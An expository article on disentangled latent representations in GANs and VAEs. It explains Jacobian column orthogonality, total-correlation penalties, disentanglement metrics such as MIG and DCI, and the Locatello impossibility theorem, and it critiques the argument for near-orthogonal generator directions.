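# Disentangled latent representations in GANs and VAEs: what near-orthogonal directions mean and how they are tested

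## Latent dimensions, factors of variation and the Jacobian

An image generator is a function that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The list is the latent vector, and each entry in it is a latent dimension. A model might have ten latent dimensions or a few hundred, while a picture has many thousands of pixel values. The pictures in a collection differ in properties such as an object's position, its size or a person's hair colour, and each such property is a factor of variation. Researchers call a generator's latent representation disentangled if each latent dimension controls one factor and does not affect the others. A user of such a generator could turn a face to the left by changing one number, without also making the person older.

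In most of this work, researchers train the model without labels for the factors, so they want a property they can compute from the generator itself. One candidate is orthogonality. To test it, they change two latent dimensions slightly, one at a time, and check whether the two resulting changes in the image are at right angles. Most of the evidence on this test comes from GANs and VAEs.

### How GANs and VAEs learn

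Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ receives a latent vector $z$, which the program draws at random from a fixed distribution (the prior), and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from $G$. The paper likens them to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity:

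$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{prior}}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise $V$ and adjusting $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step on each at a time. Early in training, the fakes are so easy to detect that the second term gives $G$ almost no gradient, so they suggested training $G$ to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

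If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half everywhere. This result is not guaranteed for actual networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the game is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence conditions fail. $V$ depends on the generator only through the images it produces, and it contains no term for individual latent dimensions or for what each one should control.

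*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). It also has two networks, but they are trained to minimise the same loss. An encoder maps an image to a region of latent space, and a decoder, which is the VAE's generator, maps latent vectors back to images. For an image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension $j$. The VAE then samples a latent vector by adding noise to the mean, $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\epsilon_j$, with a separate standard normal $\epsilon_j$ for each dimension. Because the noise is separate, the latent dimensions are uncorrelated for a given image. This assumption, called the diagonal posterior, was one choice among many for Kingma and Welling, but it later turned out to be what pushes VAEs towards orthogonality. Their prior was a standard Gaussian, in which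 the latent dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. For one image the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution for that image and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first part is the reconstruction term, which in practice is often just the squared error between the image and the decoder's output. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. With Gaussians it has a simple form:

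$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)$$

A dimension with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every image adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the image. A dimension with $\sigma_j=0.1$ adds about 1.8, even if its mean is zero. This added precision is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the larger KL term. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) describes the objective as a balance between reconstruction quality and regularisation of the latent space. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a constant β, and values above 1 penalise precision more heavily.

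### Latent traversals and the datasets behind them

The usual way to see what a latent dimension does is a latent traversal, which changes one entry of a latent vector in steps, holds the rest fixed, and shows the resulting images in a row. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) describes this for a VAE with ten latent dimensions and β = 4, trained on simple two-dimensional shapes. The encoder supplied the starting vector from a real image, and the traversal varied each dimension over three standard deviations around the prior mean. Five dimensions represented the factors behind the data. The other five had reverted to the prior, and changing them had no effect on the images. With β = 0, the model learned an entangled representation.

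In a good traversal, one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, pointed out that training objectives rarely encode this expectation, although people rely on it when they inspect a model. Traversals are a fairly weak test because a person judges a row of images by eye, from one starting image. A face that turns to the left may also get slightly paler without anyone noticing.

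A stricter check needs images whose factors are known, and three datasets recur in the literature. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, one for every combination of shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position (a sixth listed factor, colour, is always white). *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a room, one for every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. CelebA, from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2015), contains 202,599 face photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists them as showing 10,177 people. Nobody has the full list of factors behind a real photograph, so CelebA's labels cover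 only some of them.

### Where the aim came from

The idea of using one latent dimension for each factor predates both GANs and VAEs. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) sought codes whose symbols are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. Schmidhuber noted that this is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method pairs each unit of the code with a predictor, which learns to predict that unit's value from the remaining units, while the unit learns to be unpredictable. In one motivating example, a retinal image contains several objects that move independently. Neighbouring pixels on the same object are correlated, so a code with independent symbols could not just store pixels, but it could store each object's position in a different symbol.

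Twenty years later, in *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made disentangling a general goal for the field. They described an image as the result of light sources, object shapes and surface materials interacting in complicated ways, and argued that a good representation separates these factors. They distinguished disentangling from invariance, where a feature deliberately ignores some kinds of change. Since it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need, they preferred to separate as many as possible and discard little. They called the variations of the factors "in some sense orthogonal to each other" but did not say in which sense. They also expected that some factors, such as an object's position in space, would need a group of numbers rather than one.

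The definition of disentanglement as one latent dimension per factor of variation is still in use. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) applies it to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps.

The geometric version derives less directly from earlier work. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk, 2020) cites Schmidhuber and Bengio for the requirement that a small change to one latent dimension should transform the image independently of a small change to another, and writes this as an inner product close to zero. But Schmidhuber's independence concerns the values that code symbols take across a set of inputs, not the directions in which an image changes. Going from independence to perpendicularity therefore needs its own argument.

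### The Jacobian of a three-pixel generator

A very small generator is enough to define the geometric terms. Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, and the generator has two latent dimensions:

$$G(z_1,z_2)=\text{grey}+z_1\,(1,1,1)+z_2\,(1,0,-1)$$

Raising $z_1$ brightens all three pixels equally, so it controls brightness. Raising $z_2$ brightens the left pixel, darkens the right one and leaves the middle one unchanged, which tilts the lighting.

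The Jacobian $J$ is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent dimension. It has one row per pixel and one column per latent dimension:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A Jacobian column therefore gives the direction and rate of change in the image when one latent dimension changes slightly. In this example the Jacobian is the same everywhere, but in a real generator it changes from one latent vector to the next, so any statement about its columns applies only near the latent vector where it was computed. Balestriero and colleagues studied networks made of piecewise-linear parts. The latent space of such a network divides into regions, and the Jacobian is constant within each one, so changing a latent dimension without leaving a region adds a multiple of its column to the image.

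The inner product of two columns is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For brightness and tilt that is $1\cdot1+1\cdot0+1\cdot(-1)=0$. The cosine of the angle between them is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths, here $0/(\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt2)=0$. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point the same way, −1 means they point opposite ways, and 0 means they are at right angles. If every pair of columns has cosine 0, the generator has column orthogonality. Two dimensions with orthogonal columns can still affect the same pixels. Brightness and tilt both change the left and right pixels, but the products for those pixels, 1 and −1, cancel.

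The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any Jacobian as $J=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Here $V^{\top}$ rotates the latent space, $\Sigma$ stretches it along its axes by the singular values, and $U$ rotates the result into place in image space. Either rotation may include a reflection. The columns of $V$, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular latent directions whose effects on the image are also perpendicular. Every Jacobian has such a set of directions, but they do not always line up with the latent axes. They do in the three-pixel generator, where $V$ is the identity matrix and the singular values are the lengths of the Jacobian's two columns, $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ for brightness and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for tilt.

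*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) states the general rule that, if the singular values are distinct and nonzero, the columns are orthogonal exactly when $V$ only reorders the axes or flips their signs. The values must be distinct because two equal singular values do not have unique right singular vectors, so the SVD no longer picks out particular directions for them.

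### PCA, ICA and the freedom to rotate

Two classical methods for linear data illustrate the difference between orthogonality and independence. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in image space along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Its coordinates are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources and estimates those sources, whose effects need not be at right angles.

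If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent with variance 1, PCA recovers the three-pixel generator's columns, brightness first (variance 3) and tilt second (variance 2). If the tilt is replaced with a lamp that lights only the left pixel, the columns become (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), with a cosine of about 0.58. Brightness and lamp are still independent, but their effects on the image are not perpendicular, and PCA can only return perpendicular directions. It gives roughly (1.41, 1, 1), which brightens every pixel and the left one most, and (−0.59, 0.41, 0.41), which darkens the left pixel and brightens the other two, so neither direction matches the lamp. ICA could recover both original columns if the sources are not Gaussian, but Bengio and colleagues doubted that any linear mixture could describe how independent factors produce complex real-world data.

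The exception for Gaussian sources comes from a symmetry that also affects GANs and VAEs. In $d$ dimensions the standard Gaussian has density

$$p(z)=(2\pi)^{-d/2}\exp\left(-\|z\|^2/2\right)$$

which depends on the length of $z$ and not on its direction. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so if $z$ has this distribution, the rotated vector $Rz$ has it too. Now take any generator $G$ and build a second one, $G'(z)=G(Rz)$. The two produce the same images with the same probabilities, but each latent dimension of $G'$ controls a blend of whatever the dimensions of $G$ controlled. Since a GAN's discriminator receives only images, $V$ cannot favour either. For VAEs, Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotating the encoder's output and undoing the rotation in the decoder changes neither the log-likelihood nor its lower bound, as long as the prior is rotationally symmetric. Forcing the posterior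 to be diagonal breaks this symmetry.

Rotating the latent space can mix the factors that its dimensions represent. Suppose three latent dimensions in a model of faces hold azimuth $a$ (the direction the face is turned), skin brightness $s$ and hair length $h$. After one particular rotation, the first dimension holds $0.75a+0.25s+0.61h$, and the other two hold similar mixtures. The decoder can still reconstruct every face as well as before, but no dimension corresponds to a single recognizable property.

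The three new latent axes in that example are still at right angles to one another, as the old ones were. This is latent-space orthogonality, a relation between directions inside the latent space, and by itself it implies nothing about the image. The lamp generator's latent axes are perpendicular too, while their effects on the image are about 55 degrees apart. Column orthogonality is a relation in image space, and it depends on the generator. For two latent directions $u$ and $v$, the inner product of their effects is

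$$(Ju)\cdot(Jv)=u^{\top}(J^{\top}J)\,v$$

In the brightness-and-tilt generator, $J^{\top}J$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so the two latent axes are the only pair of perpendicular latent directions for which this product is zero.

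## Disentanglement as statistical independence

Suppose a simulator makes pictures of apples by sampling colour, size and position independently. Its pictures will include small green apples, small red ones and big green ones. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) used this kind of example in *β-VAE* to explain why a representation should give each independent factor its own latent dimension. A classifier that recognises the object's shape from one latent dimension keeps working when the colour changes, and what it learns about size carries over to combinations of size and colour absent from its training data.

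Independence is an attractive goal because a model can be trained toward it without labels. If the factors vary independently, a latent vector with one factor per dimension has independent dimensions, while most mixtures of factors do not. For example, if one dimension holds size plus position and another holds position alone, knowing the second gives information about the first. ICA uses this to separate linear mixtures. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call its non-Gaussian sources identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them up to reordering and rescaling. *Early Visual Concept Learning* adds an argument from neuroscience, treating independence and redundancy reduction as pressures that also shape infant vision.

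Even on this view, a good model needs latent dimensions that are independent and that are each informative about one factor. Higgins and colleagues warned that independent dimensions are not necessarily disentangled, since PCA and ICA can produce independent components that match none of the factors. Researchers have mostly trained for independence and used labelled data to measure informativeness.

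### From β-VAE to total correlation

Higgins and colleagues derived the β-VAE from the problem of reconstructing images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior below a limit. Turning the limit into a penalty gives the VAE bound with its KL term multiplied by β. They expected a larger β to make the latent dimensions more independent, like those of the prior, and to favour an efficient code by limiting information more tightly. They could not derive the best β, which depends on the data and the network. They used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for CelebA. Larger values reduced fine detail in the reconstructions.

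Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out what β multiplies. Let $q(z)$ be the encoder's distribution averaged over the whole dataset, which they call the aggregated posterior. The average KL term then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)$$

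The proof adds and subtracts $\log q(z)$ and $\log\prod_j q(z_j)$ inside the expectation and regroups the terms, using the fact that the prior is a product over dimensions. $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and latent vector, or how much information the latent vector carries about which image produced it. The middle term is the total correlation, which measures the dependence among latent dimensions and is zero only if they are independent. The last term keeps each dimension's own distribution close to its prior.

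For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.14 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.51 nats when $\rho$ is 0.8. A β-VAE lowers the total correlation, but it also penalises mutual information, so it discards some information the decoder needs.

The obvious remedy is to penalise total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, did so with FactorVAE, whose objective is the ordinary VAE bound minus

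$$\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Computing $q(z)$ would require a pass through the whole dataset at every evaluation. Kim and Mnih instead shuffled each latent dimension separately across a batch, which removes the dependence between dimensions but preserves the distribution of each. A discriminator is then trained to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, and its output $D(z)$ is used to estimate total correlation as $\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log D(z)-\log(1-D(z))]$. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has the same objective, with weight β = 1 + γ on total correlation, but estimates the penalty from the minibatch without a second network.

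Both changes improved disentanglement. On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score, against 0.73 for β-VAE with about the same reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues averaged results over 40 random initialisations for each value of β and found that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation had clearly higher disentanglement scores. The relation was weaker for β-VAE. These results are good evidence for the independence view, at least on synthetic images with independent factors, but they are averages, and the worse half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly.

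Total correlation can also be low without disentanglement. If every latent dimension reverts to the prior, total correlation is zero but the latent vector carries no information, which is why Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient. The rotations that mix Gaussian factors also leave total correlation at zero, and only a comparison with the actual factors can detect the mixing.

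### Scoring latent dimensions against known factors

Kim and Mnih's measure, usually called the FactorVAE score, starts with a batch of images that share the value of one factor and vary in all the others. The encoder turns them into latent vectors. The procedure divides each latent dimension by its standard deviation over the full dataset, then records which dimension varies least across the batch. In a disentangled model, this is the dimension that encodes the shared factor. After many batches, a classifier maps each dimension to the factor that was most often shared when that dimension varied least. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new batches, and chance accuracy with $K$ factors is $1/K$.

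Kim and Mnih's score replaced an earlier one from Higgins and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on the average differences between pairs of latent vectors. Because a linear classifier can combine several dimensions, the earlier score does not require each factor to occupy a single latent dimension (axis alignment). Kim and Mnih also showed that a β-VAE that captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale but ignored orientation still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify orientation by elimination.

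The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues needs no classifier. For each factor $v_k$, it takes the two latent dimensions with the most mutual information about that factor, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is the most information any dimension could have about it:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\ne j_k}I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

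Here $j_k$ is the most informative dimension for factor $k$. For example, a hypothetical model might have three latent dimensions and three factors. The factors have eight, four and two equally likely values, so their entropies are 3, 2 and 1 bits.

| Mutual information (bits) | Position | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| $z_2$ | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| $z_3$ | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
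| Entropy of the factor | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Normalised gap | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The gap for position is (2.4 − 0.3)/3 = 0.7, for size (1.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.1, and for colour (0.8 − 0.1)/1 = 0.7. The MIG is their average, 0.5. The gap for size is small because $z_2$ and $z_3$ both carry information about size, and this lowers the MIG. If $z_3$ carried none, the gap for size would be (1.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and the MIG would rise to 0.65.

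Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed a similar gap called Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP). For each continuous factor, SAP fits a line that predicts the factor from each latent dimension and records $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. For discrete factors, it uses classification accuracy instead. The score is the difference between the values for the best and second-best dimensions, averaged over factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out that SAP and MIG test only whether each factor sits in a single dimension. A representation could therefore score well even if one dimension carried two factors.

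Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, separated these two questions. Their DCI framework (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a regressor to predict each factor from the whole latent vector and reads off $R_{ij}$, the importance of dimension $i$ for factor $j$. Dividing row $i$ by its sum gives weights $P_{ij}$, and the disentanglement of that dimension is

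$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With three factors, a dimension split evenly between two scores $1-\log_3 2\approx0.37$. The overall score is an average that weights each dimension by its total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across the dimensions, and so measures whether one dimension or several represent that factor. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors from the latent representation.

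These scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues compared a β-VAE with their DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the encoder's means. DIP-VAE-I did better on the earlier score from Higgins and colleagues (98.7 to 95.7), but the β-VAE did better on SAP (0.55 to 0.19). The β-VAE also looked more disentangled in latent traversals, although its reconstructions were much blurrier.

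Some of the trouble comes from requiring one dimension per factor. An object's orientation is circular, and Eastwood and Williams found VAEs that used several dimensions for it, some resembling a sine or cosine of the angle. That seems a sensible way to represent an angle, but completeness, MIG and SAP all penalise it. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, also object to the choice of factors. A model that represents colour as hue and saturation scores lower if the labels use red, green and blue, though neither description is more correct.

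### Why GANs are harder to score

All four scores require known factors. MIG, SAP and DCI can use any set of images with suitable labels. The FactorVAE score also needs batches of images that share one factor while the others vary. These batches are easy to build with a simulator or a dataset containing every combination of factors, but may be impossible to build with photographs.

They also need an encoder, because they start from an image and compute its latent vector. An ordinary GAN has no encoder. Kumar and colleagues noted that early attempts to add one often produced reconstructions far from the input, sometimes showing a different kind of object. One could instead generate images and label them with a classifier, but the classifier's mistakes would affect the score.

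InfoGAN, a GAN variant from 2016, trains an extra network to recover some of the latent dimensions from the generated image and rewards the generator when this succeeds. That network can serve as an encoder for those dimensions, which a standard GAN lacks. Eastwood and Williams used it to score InfoGAN on rendered teapots that varied in two viewing angles and three colour channels. InfoGAN scored highest on disentanglement, with 0.75 against 0.66 for β-VAE using a linear regressor, and 0.91 against 0.90 using random forests. β-VAE's higher score with random forests is due to the regressor alone. Kim and Mnih found the opposite on dSprites, where a more stable version of InfoGAN learned only scale and scored poorly. They suspected that it was sensitive to the network architecture, which they had not tuned much. Two datasets are too few to rank GANs against VAEs, and a low score could also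 reflect a weak encoder attached to a good generator.

### The impossibility theorem

The rotation problem extends beyond Gaussian priors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any latent distribution with a density and at least two independent dimensions. For every such distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere each dimension of $f(z)$ depends on every dimension of $z$.

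The proof constructs $f$. Let $F$ apply to each latent dimension its own cumulative distribution function, which makes that dimension uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ turn each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian. The result is a vector of independent Gaussians, so an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries mixes them all without changing their distribution. Undoing the two earlier steps restores the original distribution:

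$$f(z)=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

For two uniform latent dimensions, $F$ changes nothing, and one suitable matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

With this choice, (0.5, 0.5) stays the same, while (0.5, 0.9) becomes roughly (0.15, 0.22), so changing only the second original dimension changes both new ones.

Suppose the true generator is $G$ with latent vector $z$. A second generator, $G(f^{-1}(\hat z))$ with latent vector $\hat z=f(z)$, produces the same images with the same probabilities. Its latent dimensions are also independent, so a penalty on total correlation is zero for both. A method that receives only images has to produce the same representation in both cases, and that representation is entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $\hat z$.

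Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had known a version of this for two decades. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that, for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, their method constructs a function $g(x_1,x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. One such function is the probability, given $x_1$, that the second variable falls below its observed value $x_2$. This probability is uniformly distributed whatever the value of $x_1$. Since $x_1$ can be any observed variable, any pixel could count as one of the independent sources. Locatello and colleagues added a direct construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with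 each other.

### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment to test how actual methods perform, which a theorem about all possible generators does not settle. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, on seven datasets. They trained each method on each dataset with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same convolutional architecture, and the researchers compared them on six disentanglement scores.

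The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed alone, and no method consistently scored highest.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether users could recognise a good run without labels, using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE bound or the estimated total correlation. None was a reliable guide. They also chose settings using labelled data and reused them elsewhere. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was also different, which is only slightly better than chance.

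Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of latent vectors sampled from the encoder, as intended, but it raised the total correlation of the encoder's means, which people usually use as the representation. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly, was the exception. The encoder's noise can explain this difference. Suppose two dimensions have means with variance 0.2 and correlation 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The sampled values then have a correlation of only 0.16. Under a Gaussian approximation, their total correlation is 0.01 nats, while that of the means is 0.51.

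The study also did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weak evidence against the value of disentanglement itself, because the test covered only one type of task and used models that often failed to disentangle, but the seed results are harder to dismiss. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, emphasises that the scores do not always agree, which accounts for some of the confusion.

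### Inductive biases and weak supervision

The usual reply to the theorem, which Locatello and colleagues also make, is that it applies to learning without inductive biases, which are features of a model or dataset that favour one solution over others that fit equally well. This reply is sound as far as the theorem goes. The scrambled generator $G(f^{-1}(\hat z))$ exists, but it may be much harder for a network of limited size to represent than $G$, and training may never reach it. In VAEs, the diagonal posterior is another such bias.

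All six methods in the experiment had biases of this kind, yet they still gave unreliable results. Duan and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a way to choose models without labels. They reasoned that disentangled VAEs trained on the same data should resemble one another, apart from the order and signs of their dimensions, while entangled ones should differ by arbitrary rotations. They therefore train the same model with many seeds and favor the runs that agree most with the others. Across 5,400 models, this method performed about as well as scores that use labels. However, it relies on VAEs converging to the same solution, and they caution that other kinds of model may not do so.

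Weak supervision is another remedy, which gives the learner extra information about the images. Suppose the images come in pairs that share one factor, such as the same object under different lighting. In a disentangled representation, the dimension for that factor has the same value in both images. In the scrambled version from the theorem, every dimension can differ, so the learner can use the pairs to tell apart two generators that it could not tell apart from single images. Locatello and colleagues suggested using such groupings, the order of frames in a video, or interaction with a scene. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* uses an additional observed variable, such as a class label, and assumes that the sources are independent once its value is known. Under suitable conditions, this identifies the sources even when the mixing is nonlinear.

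### Correlated factors

The factors discussed so far have been independent, as they are by construction in dSprites and 3D Shapes, but factors in photographs can be correlated. Kumar and colleagues point out that beards rarely occur on women in CelebA. A collection might also happen to contain more smiling men than smiling women. Kim and Mnih accepted that their definition suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

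When factors are correlated, a penalty on total correlation can favor a model that mixes them over one that separates them. For example, if two Gaussian factors $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a model that stores $a$ in one dimension and $b$ in the other has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. If it stores $b-0.8a$ in the second dimension instead, the total correlation drops to zero. But a traversal that raises the first dimension by 1 and holds the second fixed then raises $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.8.

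Mild correlation between factors may do only limited harm to disentanglement in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces that varied only in pose, with some combinations of the two pose angles up to four times as common as others. Disentangled models became less likely overall, but β-TCVAE still produced some in every condition and did better than β-VAE and InfoGAN. It is unclear how far this extends to the much stronger dependencies in real photographs.

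Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and reject statistical independence as a way to define factors. They argue that hair length and gender are clearly different concepts, although each helps to predict the other. They instead define factors by their orthogonal effects on the image, and say that this also avoids the impossibility theorem.

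## Disentanglement as orthogonal change in the image

Defining factors by their effects on the image has a practical advantage over defining them by their statistics. The effects are the columns of the generator's Jacobian, which anyone with the generator can compute without labels or an encoder. The calculation therefore works for GANs as well as VAEs, and it does not depend on how often two factors occur together. It can also distinguish some generators that produce the same images and have the same total correlation. It is harder to explain why the effects of different factors should be perpendicular.

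### Generators made of affine pieces

Balestriero and colleagues approached the question through the structure of the networks. A typical generator alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix $W$ and add constants $b$, and simple activation functions. One such function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. For a given latent vector, each unit therefore multiplies its value either by 1 or by that constant. If $q$ lists these multipliers, a layer with input $v$ computes

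$$\mathrm{diag}(q)\,(Wv+b)$$

All latent vectors that give the same multipliers in every layer form one region $\omega$ of latent space. Within the region the multipliers are constants, so the whole network reduces to one matrix and one added vector:

$$G(z)=A_\omega z+b_\omega$$

Functions of this form are affine. The slope matrix $A_\omega$ is the product of the weight matrices and multipliers, and it equals the Jacobian everywhere in the region. Software can compute it by differentiating $G$ at any latent vector in that region. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) present this link between neural networks and continuous piecewise-linear functions as a mathematical foundation for deep learning.

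The columns of $A_\omega$ can change abruptly at the border of a region. Suppose a generator has two latent dimensions and two pixels. The first pixel is $z_1+z_2$ and the second is $z_1-z_2$, and a leaky ReLU shrinks either one to a tenth of its value if it is negative. The slope matrix is the first of these two where both sums are positive, and the second where only $z_1-z_2$ is negative:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.1&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

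The columns are perpendicular in the first region, but in the second they have a cosine of 0.98, so the two latent dimensions change the image in almost the same way. In a large network the change between neighbouring regions is usually smaller, because they tend to differ in the state of only a few units. Even so, a claim that a generator has orthogonal columns needs to be tested in every region, or at least in a large sample of them.

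### The argument for near-orthogonal columns

Let $\delta_d$ be the vector with a 1 in position $d$ and zeros elsewhere. For two different dimensions $d$ and $d'$ and a small step $\varepsilon$, Balestriero and colleagues write their requirement of independent changes as

$$\big\langle G(z)-G(z+\varepsilon\delta_d),\;G(z)-G(z+\varepsilon\delta_{d'})\big\rangle\approx0$$

Their Proposition 4 follows in a few lines. Choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that all three latent vectors lie in the same region. The added vector $b_\omega$ then cancels, and so does $A_\omega z$:

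$$G(z)-G(z+\varepsilon\delta_d)=-\varepsilon A_\omega\delta_d=-\varepsilon a_d$$

where $a_d$ is column $d$ of the slope matrix. The same holds for $d'$, so the inner product of the two image changes is $\varepsilon^2\langle a_d,a_{d'}\rangle$. The factor $\varepsilon^2$ is a positive constant, which leaves

$$\langle a_d,a_{d'}\rangle\approx0$$

for every pair of dimensions in every region.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the inner product of the image changes is 10,000 times smaller than that of the columns, so it would be close to zero for almost any generator. A value near zero is therefore informative only after the inner product is rescaled. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ removes the effect of the step size, and dividing instead by the product of the lengths of the two changes gives the cosine.

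Balestriero and colleagues define disentanglement by orthogonal changes in the image, then correctly show that such changes require orthogonal columns. The proof depends on having orthogonality in the definition. It would fail if the definition required only independent factors with one latent dimension each, because the brightness and lamp generator meets that requirement and its columns are 55 degrees apart. Proposition 4 is still useful because it turns a requirement about images into one about a matrix, but it gives no reason to think that rotating an object and moving it sideways have perpendicular effects.

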